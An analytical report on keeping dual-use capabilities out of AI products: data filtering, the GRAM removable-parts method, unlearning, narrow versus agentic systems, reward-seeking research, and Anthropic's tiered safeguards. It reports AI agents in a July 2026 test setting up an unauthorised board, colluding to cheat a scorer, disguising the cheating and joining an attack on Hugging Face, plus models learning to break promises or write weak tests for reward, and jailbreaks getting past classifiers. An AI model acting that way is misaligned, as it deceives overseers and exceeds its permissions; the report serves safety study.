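GRAM's results were very close to those of filtering in every column, while the effect of unlearning wore off almost completely. The removed topics still scored 0.77 because predicting a story about aliens mostly requires plain English, which the model learned from the other stories. The same problem is much more serious in real dual-use subjects.

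The second experiment used an 800-million-parameter model and realistic data. The researchers trained the model on about 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens on each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, a proxy for specialised code. Deleting a group removed its subject about as well as never training on it, and general performance stayed close to that of the ordinary model. The researchers compared five of the 16 configurations directly with filtered models. With all four groups switched on at once, a combination never used in training, the model did as well on virology as with the virology group alone.

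Finally, they trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and GRAM's results stayed close to filtering's at every size. On the removed subjects, larger models fell further behind ordinary models of the same size, but Roland and colleagues note in their summary of the work that the larger models still did better than smaller ones in absolute terms. The evidence is weaker for the two largest sizes, which had only one run each.

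GRAM may even beat filtering when the data is badly labelled, as real data usually is. When the researchers hid the labels on half of the training data, the filtered model still learned much of the forbidden material, because a filter treats unlabelled text as general. It scored 0.85 on that material, while GRAM scored 0.60. This is probably because, once a group has started to specialise in virology, unlabelled virology text mostly changes that group too. However, the researchers hid labels at random, whereas a real classifier is more likely to miss the same kind of document repeatedly.

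A simpler method did nearly as well in most of these tests. It trains a model on filtered data and then trains a small add-on for each dangerous subject. But the add-ons interfered with one another when several were active, and they lost much of their advantage when labels were missing.

The biggest limitation is that all these scores measure how well a model predicts the next word. The researchers did not test whether the GRAM models could plan an experiment or find a flaw in a program. They also don't know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says that GRAM has not been applied to any of the company's production models and that "we're not sure it ever will be."

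Even so, AE Studio's *GRAM momentum edition*, a company newsletter, reports that Amodei named the method among the promising ways to make open-weight models safer. A developer could delete the dangerous groups before publishing the weights, leaving no hidden virology for users to recover. AE Studio has an obvious interest in reporting this, but the argument is sound if the dangerous knowledge really is in those groups.

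### Entanglement

Sometimes a model uses the same weights for both harmless and harmful work, which researchers call entanglement. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, a paper from October 2026, gives three reasons for it. First, a security engineer and an attacker use the same words, so a model gives their questions similar internal representations. Second, the early layers build general concepts needed for both kinds of request, which mostly diverge in later layers. Third, a model stores more features than it has dimensions to hold them, so individual neurons represent several features at once.

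*Mark, Don't Erase* roughly measures how much a model's internal activations for hazardous biology questions overlap with those for ordinary virology questions. When the researchers plotted both sets on a two-dimensional map, 43% of the virology questions fell inside the region that held 90% of the hazardous ones.

*ConceptGuard* (Kale and Harris, 2026) tests whether unlearning methods can suppress harmful uses of a concept while keeping harmless ones. It contains 2,583 pairs of examples covering 68 concepts, such as cybersecurity and social engineering, and each pair has one harmful and one harmless use of the same concept. Kale and Harris tried four unlearning methods on four models. All the methods reduced harmful memorisation, but they also damaged useful answers, and the resulting models were much worse at telling the two uses apart than a model trained only on the harmless examples.

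The October paper tries to solve this by limiting which activations a weight change can affect. It records the activations that harmless questions produce in the last quarter of the model's layers and finds the main directions in which they vary. If the columns of a matrix *V* hold those directions, the matrix *P* = *I* − *VV*ᵀ removes them from any activation *h*. The method then makes every weight change, Δ*W*, act on *Ph* instead of *h*. If *h* lies entirely in the harmless directions, *Ph* = 0, so Δ*W* · *Ph* = 0 and the change has no effect. The harmless directions took up only about 8% of the dimensions in those layers, which seems to leave plenty of room for removing dangerous knowledge.

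The method taught the model to refuse harmful requests but removed almost none of its dangerous knowledge. On Qwen3.5-4B, the share of harmful requests that got a helpful answer fell from 17.9% to 1.5%, and the model still answered harmless requests. But its score on WMDP's cybersecurity questions fell only from 49.3% to 48.0%. The paper also reports that its method resisted retraining, but this is weak evidence because there was only about one percentage point to recover.

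Another model, Granite-4.2-3B, did lose cybersecurity knowledge, but the loss was hardly separate from its loss of general knowledge. Its cybersecurity score fell from 38.4% to 28.1%, while its score on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, fell from 52.4% to 32.3%. Guessing earns 25% on both tests, so the model lost about 77% of its cybersecurity knowledge and 73% of its general knowledge. The geometric guarantee covers only activations like those of the sample questions, and most of a model's knowledge lies outside any sample.

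Entanglement also leads researchers to disagree about whether removing hazardous knowledge makes a model safer. *Mark, Don't Erase* argues that a model refuses more precisely when it retains that knowledge. Across 24 training runs that varied how much hazardous knowledge the model kept, models that kept more were better at refusing hazardous questions without refusing harmless ones, although the correlation was moderate (0.54). Rathi and Radford found what looks like the opposite. After being trained to refuse medical questions, their token-filtered model refused them twice as often as an unfiltered one and rarely refused anything else.

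Rathi and Radford's model only had to tell medicine from everything else, which is easy when medicine is the one subject it has never seen. It was bad at telling one branch of medicine from another. *Mark, Don't Erase* tested questions closely related to the dangerous ones, which a model can tell apart only if it understands the subject. So a developer who can give up a whole subject may do better with a model that never learned it, while one who needs to sell most of the subject may do better with a model that knows it and refuses dangerous questions. The second option works only if the weights stay on the developer's servers, as *Mark, Don't Erase* assumes.

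### Facts and skills

A popular explanation for the mixed results is that facts are easier to keep out of a model than skills. The result of a particular virus experiment may appear in only a handful of papers, and a model trained without them cannot learn it from the rest of its training data. The ability to reason about code is harder to keep out because a model learns a little of it from every program in that data.

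Some of the evidence fits. Bengio and colleagues report that filtering seems to work better against broad domains of knowledge than against narrower behaviours. Opus 5, which Anthropic says it did not deliberately train on hacking, became good at it anyway. GRAM's cybersecurity group learned from academic papers on security, networks and operating systems, while ordinary code in every language except Lisp stayed in the general part. Deleting the group removes what the papers taught but leaves the programming practice that worries people, about 2.4 billion tokens' worth.

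O'Brien and colleagues offer a related explanation for why filtering suppressed hazardous biology knowledge in their models but has often failed to make models less toxic. They suggest that scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small part of the data, whereas a tendency such as rudeness needs no precise knowledge. This supports the part of the popular explanation that concerns facts but not the part that concerns skills, because rudeness isn't a skill and their experiments didn't test one.

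Other results fit less well. Granite's score on the WMDP cybersecurity questions fell along with its general knowledge, even though those questions are multiple-choice and mostly test facts. Unlearning may be the cause, since filtering did much better with biology. But the best results for biology come from filtering and the worst for cybersecurity come from unlearning, so we can't tell how much of the difference is due to the subject. A fair test, which none of these experiments provides, would remove knowledge of hazardous biology and exploit development from the same model by the same method, then measure laboratory planning and hacking as well as vaccine work and ordinary programming.

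The explanation is probably right about the main examples, but I would draw the dividing line by how much harmless text teaches the same thing. Details of a rare attack technique are facts about hacking, and a filter might well remove them. Working out why a laboratory procedure failed is a skill that ordinary biology papers teach, and a person making a weapon would need it too. WMDP's biology questions can't show whether filtering affects that skill, because they test what a model knows rather than what it can help someone do. A model that scores at chance on them could still help someone making a weapon with their laboratory work.

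### When a model can look up or work out what it was not taught

Many AI products can search the web, so a model may be able to look up facts it was never taught. O'Brien and colleagues tested how filtered models perform when given the missing information, using 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The models did well when they were given the abstract that contained the answer, because filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to read and use them. Adding circuit breaking made the models worse at using hazardous text they were given, but no combination of defences withstood retraining combined with supplying the text.

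The test favored the attacker, because someone had already found the right passage. A novice may not know which paper matters or which of two conflicting papers to believe, and a model trained on the subject could provide that guidance. The researchers also note that a person with a search engine could look up the same passage directly, so the model adds less in such cases. Filtering therefore helps most when the information is scattered, obscure or hard to judge, and least when the answer is on a single public page.

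A more capable model might also work out what the filter removed. Rathi and Radford suggest that the benefits of filtering could shrink again in very large models, which may learn a dangerous ability from the few examples that slip through or from a few found with a search tool. They still favor filtering, because a model that has to reason at length to reach a dangerous answer gives monitoring software more chances to detect it. This works only if the software can read the model's reasoning.

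Under Roland and colleagues' announcement on the forum LessWrong, a reader asked whether GRAM would remain useful once models could re-derive missing knowledge. The reply, similarly, was that a user who has to feed a model huge amounts of virology gives the developer something to flag and must also pay for the computing power to process it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could even make a product of this by selling a filtered model to everyone and connecting it to a database of sensitive material only for customers it trusts.

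All of these benefits except the extra cost require a company that can watch what users do or control what the model reads. No company can do either once people run an open-weight model on their own computers. Kyle O'Brien, lead author of *Deep Ignorance*, worries that companies treat filtering as a robust solution for such models. O'Brien expects aggressive filtering to work for a time but writes that "it won't hold up as model capabilities improve". O'Brien wants open-weight developers to invest immediately in ways to stop a model from reasoning about dangerous material that someone else supplies.

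## Whether narrower or less autonomous systems would avoid the danger

Filtering and unlearning both aim to produce a general-purpose model that lacks certain capabilities. A developer could instead sell a system that works in only one field, or one that only gives advice and doesn't act. Both are forms of separation in design, but they reduce different risks. A narrow system has few abilities that people could misuse outside its field. An advice-only system can't carry out an attack by itself, but a person could still use its advice to carry one out.

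### Narrow systems in dangerous fields

In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues, working with the small American company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, showed that a very narrow system can still be dangerous. Their model only proposed molecules. The company used it to look for medicines, so its scoring rewarded molecules that might treat a disease and penalised those likely to be poisonous. For a conference on the misuse of new technology, the researchers changed the scoring to reward toxicity instead. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design, reports that the system generated tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including known chemical weapons and new structures that the software predicted to be even more toxic.

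The researchers made none of the molecules, and such predictions can be wrong. According to the review, the experiment showed how easily someone can redirect a drug-design system, but not that the new structures were poisonous. Anyone wanting a weapon would also have to make the substance, which is a serious obstacle for most people.

The company could not have left toxicity out of its system. *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* explains that drug developers use toxicity models to find out early whether a candidate might damage the heart or the liver. A system without such a model would propose medicines that hurt patients. Software that avoids poisons needs a measure of how poisonous a molecule is, and someone can use the same measure to find poisons. Avoiding poisons is more closely tied to finding them than repairing software is to attacking it, because attacking software takes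 some extra skill.

Later developers have added safeguards. The paper on *HybridMolGen*, a newer molecule generator, acknowledges that the same method could produce toxic compounds and describes mandatory toxicity filters. These filters should prevent accidents and casual misuse, but they do less to stop a skilled person who has the model and its code. The developers plan to publish trained versions of the model.

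Biologists have tried leaving out data instead. In 2025 the Arc Institute in California published Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from all the main branches of life. It can predict the effects of mutations and write new sequences. Its developers excluded viruses that infect people, animals and plants from the training data, and the published model was poor at predicting those viruses' sequences.

However, anyone can download Evo 2's weights. James Black and colleagues (2025) trained the model further on viruses that infect humans, and it became better at predicting related sequences it had not seen. This only partly recovered the missing ability. On one task relevant to misuse, the retrained model scored 0.6, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect performance scores 1. The exclusion therefore made misuse harder without ruling it out. It also hindered legitimate users, since the published model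 gives a vaccine laboratory little help with the viruses it most needs to understand.

### Narrow systems in harmless fields

Route planners are a much better example of a safe narrow system. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, used Google Maps as an example of safe AI more than a decade ago. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first published in 2016, quotes his argument at length. Google Maps scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, displays the best one and lets the driver decide. Millions of people find this useful, and reversing the score would only give them slow routes.

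Google Maps is not perfectly harmless, because drivers who all follow its advice can make traffic worse, as Branwen notes. But comparing it with drug design suggests a rough test for any narrow product, which is to ask what it would do if someone reversed its goal. Narrowness protects people if the reversed product would do little harm, but protects them much less if the product has to measure harm in order to avoid it.

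Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, doubt that narrow systems can be valuable enough. In *What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare ChatGPT with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Deep Blue did not transform the economy, which they attribute to its narrowness. Their argument is too strong as a general rule, since Google Maps is narrow and still very valuable. But they are right that ChatGPT's customers are paying for help with tasks that no developer anticipated.

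### Why tools tend to become agents

Karnofsky distinguished a tool, which works out the best action and shows it to the user, from an agent, which works out the best action and then takes it. Since the calculation is the same, a developer could apparently keep most of the benefit without letting the system act. Branwen argues that this fails for two reasons.

One obstacle to keeping AI systems less autonomous is economic. If people initially account for a share *h* of the time a job takes, AI can speed up the whole job by at most a factor of 1/*h*, however fast it becomes. That limit is two if human checks take half the time, and ten if they take a tenth. As the AI gets faster, people account for more of the remaining time, so a company gains more by removing them from the process.

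People may also stop being useful for checking AI systems' output. In "advanced chess", where humans play with the help of chess programs, the humans originally contributed a lot by choosing among the programs' suggestions. But by about 2007, according to Branwen, human mistakes, including misclicks, increasingly decided games.

Branwen also argues that acting makes a system better at thinking. A system can learn more from the same amount of data if it chooses which examples to study, what to look up and which experiment to run next. A medical trial that can stop early when the result is clear often needs fewer patients than one with a fixed size. Similarly, a programmer who can run a program finds the bug sooner than one who can only read it.

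Branwen adds a proof that agents are at least as good as tools, because an agent can always choose to do nothing except answer questions, in which case it is a tool. The proof assumes that the agent has learned when to refrain from acting, which is what people worry agents won't learn. It also compares only performance, and a system could be better at its job than any tool and still be a bad thing to release.

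*Tools want to become agents* also argues that if someone asks a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal, the plan may well be to let the AI carry it out, because the AI is the most capable resource available. The person can still say no, but would be rejecting the plan the tool ranked best.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a narrow task can require broadly useful abilities. They describe hearing senior people in AI propose building a highly persuasive system that would talk politicians into banning dangerous AI. The system would never need a robot or a laboratory. But to persuade people who are on their guard, it would have to predict their reactions and steer them towards a particular conclusion. Those abilities are useful for many other tasks, just as a system trained to drive red cars, they say, will also drive blue ones.

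They are less worried about an AI that only produces mathematical proofs for a computer to check. But they ask which theorem would stop somebody else from building a dangerous AI, and nobody has given them one. In their view, people describe such systems as narrow when discussing risks and as almost unlimited when discussing benefits.

This is a good criticism of plans to save the world with a harmless AI. It is much weaker against ordinary products, because a law firm that wants help with contracts doesn't expect the software to prevent a catastrophe. Ordinary products have a more mundane problem, which is that the abilities they need for their work can also get them around barriers that somebody put there on purpose. An AI that moves a company's records to a new system over a weekend has to plan the work, try something else when a step fails, and use whatever accounts and programs it needs.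 If its training rewarded only finished jobs, it may have learned to treat a security rule as one more fault to work around.

### Systems without goals

Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, thinks developers can separate understanding from acting. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" in which one part generates theories that could explain observations and another uses those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. Ordinary language models learn to imitate what people write, including people pursuing goals. A Scientist AI would instead treat a statement as something a person wrote, which may or may not be true, and try to infer what is true.

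Such a system could help researchers, but its most interesting use is as a guard. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action causes harm and block it if the probability were too high. Buyers could then keep their agents, though some of their agents' actions would be blocked. This answers much of Branwen's economic argument, since a computer can check an action far faster than a person can. But the guard would have to foresee consequences about as well as the agent does, or it could miss harmful actions.

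The Scientist AI is designed to have no goals, but a user could supply one. They could repeatedly ask it which action would best achieve that goal and connect its answers to a program that carries them out, which would undo the separation.

The 2025 paper is a research plan and reports no working system of this kind. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, that year to pursue the plan.

Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested a more modest proposal, a training method called MONA, which rewards each step according to how sensible an overseer thinks it is and ignores how the step turns out later. This removes the incentive to set up a trick that only works several steps later. In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It learned to write tests so easy that faulty programs passed them when it was trained with ordinary reinforcement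 learning, but not when it was trained with MONA. However, a model trained with MONA can't learn a brilliant plan whose early steps look pointless to the overseer, and some buyers will want such plans. The experiments were also small compared with the training of a commercial agent.

### What models learn from being graded

MONA responds to a more general problem that researchers call reward-seeking. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores what the model does, and the model may learn to aim for a high score instead of what its developer wanted. This is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and an obedient one behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developer wanted.

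*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell them apart. The researchers, from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, used copies of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and another on documents with those preferences reversed. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

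| Share of attempts in which the model broke its promise | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Documents say the grader rewards finishing | 40% | 87% |
| Documents say the grader rewards honesty | 24% | 9% |
| Difference | 16 points | 78 points |

The late copy was therefore far more sensitive to what it had learned about the grader. The researchers found a similar but less even trend in harmless coding style choices, such as which quotation marks to use. When the documents set two parties other than the grader against each other, the results changed comparatively little during training. This makes it less likely that the late copy had merely become better at absorbing documents.

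The experiment covers one training run of an older model, and OpenAI also puts the models it sells through safety training. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, posted on LessWrong by vigji on 4 December 2026, reports that the effect did not appear when the experiment was repeated on Olmo 3, an open model with published copies from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. This was a small course project, but it is a reason not to assume that all such training produces reward-seekers.

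One possible explanation is the variety of the training. Teun van der Weij and colleagues, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), present a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a given amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many kinds of task, such as reward-seeking.

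Suppose, for example, that a developer can afford 10,000 practice runs. If they are split evenly among 10 kinds of task, the model gets 1,000 runs to learn the tricks specific to each kind. If they are split among 1,000 kinds, it gets only 10. But a habit of working out what the grader rewards could improve with all 10,000 runs in both cases, so it has a greater advantage over task-specific tricks when the training is varied.

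*Physics of RL*, an earlier post with a simpler mathematical model, reached the same conclusion, assuming that reward-seeking helps on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. The post cautions that "we shouldn't take this particular toy model too seriously". A commenter pointed out that a reward-seeker that still needs the special skills for every task may gain little from thinking about the grader.

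If the prediction is right, narrow systems have an advantage unrelated to what they know, because training a model on one kind of task favors general strategies less than training it on varied tasks. Making a general-purpose model advise instead of act would not have this effect. An adviser trained on the same varied tasks could still learn to say whatever scores well, though it would have fewer ways to act on what it learned.

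### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents did have ways to act in July 2026, when the company was testing them on ExploitGym, the collection of real software flaws that Anthropic also used to test Mythos Preview. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, later investigated the agents' behaviour with Redwood Research. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, summarised the findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

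One agent concluded that it could not solve its task legitimately and set up a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be working separately, used the board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours they had a way to cheat on any of the tasks. They wrongly expected the automatic scorer to reject answers if it detected cheating, so they spent days trying to make the cheating look legitimate. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work, and about 700 agents joined it. In their written reasoning, they most often said they were doing it to learn how the scorer worked.

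The agents persisted even when the honest result was failure. METR's full report estimates that 30–40% of the target programs were impossible to exploit through the intended flaw, so an agent that gave up and said so would often have been right. The investigators call the main model involved the "highly-persistent internal model". OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. But the full report also quotes one agent that recognised the activity as malicious and decided to avoid it.

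The agents' interest in the scorer resembles what Højmark and colleagues measured, but nobody has shown that the same kind of training caused it. METR's inquiry was too limited to tell. Three people worked at OpenAI for a total of six days and concentrated on one week of activity, according to the opening of METR's report, reposted by beSpacific. The agreement with OpenAI also excluded the effectiveness of the company's safeguards from the inquiry. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies and wants investigations into how training and working conditions produce the motives behind them.

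An AI adviser that could not run programs could not have carried out this attack or taken the test, which requires a system to try an exploit, see what happens and try again. OpenAI had attempted a compromise by having capable agents work in isolated environments, but the isolation failed.

### What buyers would give up

Some buyers, such as a hospital that only wants help with staff rotas, would lose very little with narrow tools. A business with fifty different office tasks would need many of them, along with people to move information between them, and would still have no tool for tasks nobody foresaw.

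Limiting an AI system's autonomy reduces its usefulness most on long jobs. Claude Opus 5.5 moved 680,000 lines of code in under a day. A person who had to approve every line, reading 500 an hour, would need 1,360 hours, or 34 working weeks. Few customers would pay for that when a rival's agent finishes the job overnight.

Customers could accept an agent with limited autonomy. It could work on a copy of the code with no internet connection, stop when a rule blocks it, and hand over the result for people to test before they use it. The customer would keep most of the speed but would sometimes come back in the morning to an unfinished job. After the Hugging Face incident, many customers might consider that a fair tradeoff, provided the isolation holds.

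Companies are making their systems more autonomous. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, also from Yudkowsky and Soares's website, says that AI laboratories are trying to make their models more agentic because it makes business sense and users want it. The industry newsletter SemiAnalysis describes a shift towards testing models on real work and having them operate alone for longer. The laboratories also use their own agents. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI aims to have autonomous AI researchers by March 2028, and requiring a person to approve each experiment would defeat the purpose.

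## Whether the product can be sold while the dangerous use is withheld

Many customers want a capable general-purpose model that can act for them, so a company may prefer to sell one and control what people do with it. Anthropic tried this on 9 June 2026, when it released the same model under two names. Anyone could buy Claude Fable 5, which had safeguards against cyberattacks and weapons work. Claude Mythos 5 lacked some of those safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of security teams and infrastructure companies.

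Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* notes that less than three months before the release, Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were good enough for such a model. The released model still had the dangerous capability, and Anthropic was betting that it could keep most customers from using that capability.

### How the safeguards work

A request to Fable 5 goes through these steps:

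1. Safeguard classifiers check the request and the model's answer for signs of hacking, dangerous biology or chemistry, or attempts to copy the model by distillation.
2. If they flag nothing, Fable 5 answers as well as Mythos 5 would.
3. If they flag something, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the customer gets a notice.

At launch, Anthropic reported that the classifiers intervened, on average, in fewer than 5% of sessions, so customers kept nearly all of what they were paying for. For example, the payments company Stripe used Fable 5 to make a change throughout 50 million lines of code in a day. Stripe estimated the job would have taken a team more than two months by hand.

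Redirecting a request to Opus 4.8 inconveniences an honest customer less than refusing it, because Opus 4.8 is still a good model. But redirecting is only safe if the weaker model can't do the dangerous task. With safeguards off, Opus 4.8 built about a tenth as many Firefox exploits as Mythos 5, so it was much less dangerous but not harmless.

In Anthropic's own hacking tests, Fable 5 made no progress with its classifiers on, but those tests didn't include any attempt to get around the classifiers, which a criminal would try first. In other tests that did, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. They found none, though the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) made progress towards one in a brief first attempt.

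Ten criminals working full time would exceed a thousand hours in under three weeks. Anthropic admits that it probably can't prevent every universal jailbreak, and says it wants to make them slow and difficult enough that it can catch people before they use one widely. It needs records to do this, so it began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. This kind of separation therefore requires some loss of privacy.

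### Why nearly every redirected session is harmless

Malicious sessions probably make up much less than 5% of the total, so classifiers that redirect 5% of sessions would redirect mostly harmless ones. Suppose 100 of every million sessions are malicious (an invented number). Even if the classifiers catch all 100, they also redirect 49,900 harmless sessions, which is 99.8% of the sessions they redirect.

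Even a good test for something very rare produces mostly false alarms unless it is extremely accurate. For half of the redirected sessions to be malicious, the classifiers could wrongly redirect only 100 of 999,900 harmless sessions, or about 0.01%.

In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz urges Anthropic to bring the rate down to 1% and then to 0.1%, while accepting that the problem is hard and that missing a real attack is worse than a false alarm. On the same invented assumptions, even those rates would mean mostly false alarms:

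| Share of sessions redirected | Sessions redirected | Harmless share of those |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,000 | 99.8% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 99% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 90% |

Safeguards can still be worth the cost of their false alarms. If each false alarm costs a customer $2 in lost time and poorer work, the 49,900 false alarms cost about $100,000. The safeguards are then worth having if they prevent more than about $1,000 of harm per malicious session. One ransomware attack on a hospital would do far more damage than that. But only harm that the attacker couldn't have done with another model should count, and that amount shrinks as other models improve.

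The safeguards also affect some users much more than the average. Someone writing marketing copy may never trigger a classifier, whereas at launch Fable 5 passed most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8, so a biologist who bought Fable 5 for work in biology mostly got the older model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* defends the tradeoff on the ground that misuse in biology could be catastrophic. The company has since changed these safeguards and says they now raise substantially fewer false alarms.

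The block on distillation is a little different because it also protects Anthropic's business. Anthropic says it blocks distillation because a copied model could reach the public without safeguards. That danger is real, but the company would have good reason to stop competitors from copying its best product even if the danger didn't exist.

### Four categories of cyber use

A classifier for hacking needs a rule about what counts as hacking. A few weeks after Fable 5 went on sale, Anthropic published its rule, which sorts requests into four categories.

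| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Building exploits, authorised test attacks on a client's systems, finding flaws that other widely available models would miss | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to people it knows to be legitimate |
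| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, installing patches, studying logs | Allow, apart from false alarms |

Some prohibited activities also have legitimate uses. For instance, defenders regularly practise hiding from security software. Anthropic puts these activities in the top category because it thinks they help attackers far more than defenders.

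High-risk dual use is the hardest category for a classifier. A security firm testing a bank and a gang robbing one may send exactly the same request, and the difference is whether the bank agreed to the attack. Better training can't solve this because the request doesn't contain that information, so the company has to find out who the customer is.

The rule about finding flaws is unusual because it depends on what other companies sell. If widely available models can find a flaw, Anthropic wants Fable 5 to find it too, so that the owner can fix it. If only Fable 5 could find it, Anthropic wants the request blocked. A blocked request could therefore be allowed months later, once widely available models can find the same flaw, even if Fable 5 hasn't changed.

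Anthropic calls the blocked part of the low-risk category its safety margin. The company sets the classifiers to allow only requests that look very clearly safe, so they also block requests that are probably harmless. It made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A larger margin causes more false alarms but gives some protection against jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks get a request only slightly past the boundary, and when the margin is wide, requests just past the boundary are still fairly harmless.

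### The export controls of June 2026

Anthropic was soon in a dispute with the US government over the safety margin. On 12 June, three days after the release, the government applied export controls to both models and ordered Anthropic to keep them from foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality. Anthropic therefore shut off both models for every user.

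The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had got past Fable 5's safeguards. Ordinary code repair overlapped with finding vulnerabilities. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the administration worried that military or intelligence agencies in China, Russia and other countries could misuse advanced models.

On 26 June, the government let a small set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, a date also given in Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July with a new classifier. Sobhan reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick,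 kept the right to reimpose the controls.

Anthropic argued that the government had overestimated the danger. It tested other models, and several weaker ones, including Opus 4.8 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws that Amazon had reported. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to show how to exploit one of the flaws. Every model Anthropic tried could do this too, even the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5.

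Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, objected that the controls hurt the wrong people. Jeremy Kahn (2026) reports in Fortune that she thought what Fable 5 had done was among the most valuable things an AI model can do for defenders, and that this outweighed any help it gave attackers. She wrote that the weakness "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse for defence. Anthropic had asked Moussouris to review Amazon's report, so she wasn't a complete outsider. But about 100 security professionals also signed an open letter opposing the controls and warning against taking the best tools from defenders while Chinese models were improving quickly.

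The new classifier is some evidence for Moussouris's view. Anthropic says it blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases, so in a narrow sense the company did fix the weakness. But the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, a problem of the kind she predicted. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic says could find the same flaws. For the flaws in Amazon's report, the fix therefore removed almost no danger and made the product somewhat worse.

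The government could reply that Amazon's report contained only a few examples, and that the same method might have led Fable 5 to find flaws that no weaker model could. Anthropic says the method exposed no such ability. Anthropic and Moussouris have the better case about this bypass on the published evidence, although most of that evidence comes from Anthropic.

The episode also shows that separating access depends on knowing who the customers are. The government's order was about foreigners, but Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so everyone lost access. Even the American security teams that Anthropic had already vetted for Mythos 5 lost it for two weeks. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch", and it gave them a reason to want European AI that Washington can't turn off.

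### Measuring a jailbreak

Part of the trouble in June was that there was no agreed way to rate a jailbreak's severity. Anthropic has since drafted one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It rates a jailbreak from 0 to 4 based on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work is needed to turn it into a real attack, and how easily someone could discover it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets 0 overall, regardless of the other factors.

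Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a very serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell just before it became public would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score 0 today, because every security scanner already detects the flaw. The bypass that Amazon found would presumably have scored very low, if Anthropic is right about the weaker models. But a company that sells the model has an interest in low scores, and the draft leaves room for judgement, so outsiders would need to do some of the scoring.

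### Looser rules for a less dangerous model

Anthropic put much looser safeguards on its next model, Opus 5, which it had not deliberately trained to hack and which was weaker at building exploits. The classifiers let Opus 5 search source code for flaws. They block it from generating exploits, carrying out test attacks, or looking for flaws in compiled programs. Anthropic considers this last activity more typical of attackers because they often don't have the source code. Before release, the company expected these classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's.

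If every redirection in the invented example had been for hacking, an 85% cut would reduce the number from 50,000 to 7,500. That would let 42,500 more customer sessions go ahead without interference, although 98.7% of the sessions still redirected would be harmless.

So separation in training and separation in access can work together, because a model with less of the dangerous skill needs a smaller safety margin, and honest customers get more use out of it. Mowshowitz thinks that this bought Anthropic some time but won't work for long. Later events suggest the same. Opus 5.5 soon closed the gap in hacking, and Anthropic now vets customers who want that model's full cyber abilities.

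### Verified access

Vetting is meant to tell a security firm from a gang, which a classifier can't do. Anthropic vets security teams through its Cyber Verification Program and biologists through its Life Sciences Verification Program. The permissions are separate, at least in the plan Anthropic announced in June, under which approved biologists would get Fable 5 without its biology and chemistry safeguards but with its cyber safeguards still in place. GRAM, the training method with removable parts, would give a company similar control by deleting the knowledge from the model. Verified access relies instead on rules about who may ask for what, which are easier to change but leave all the knowledge in the model.

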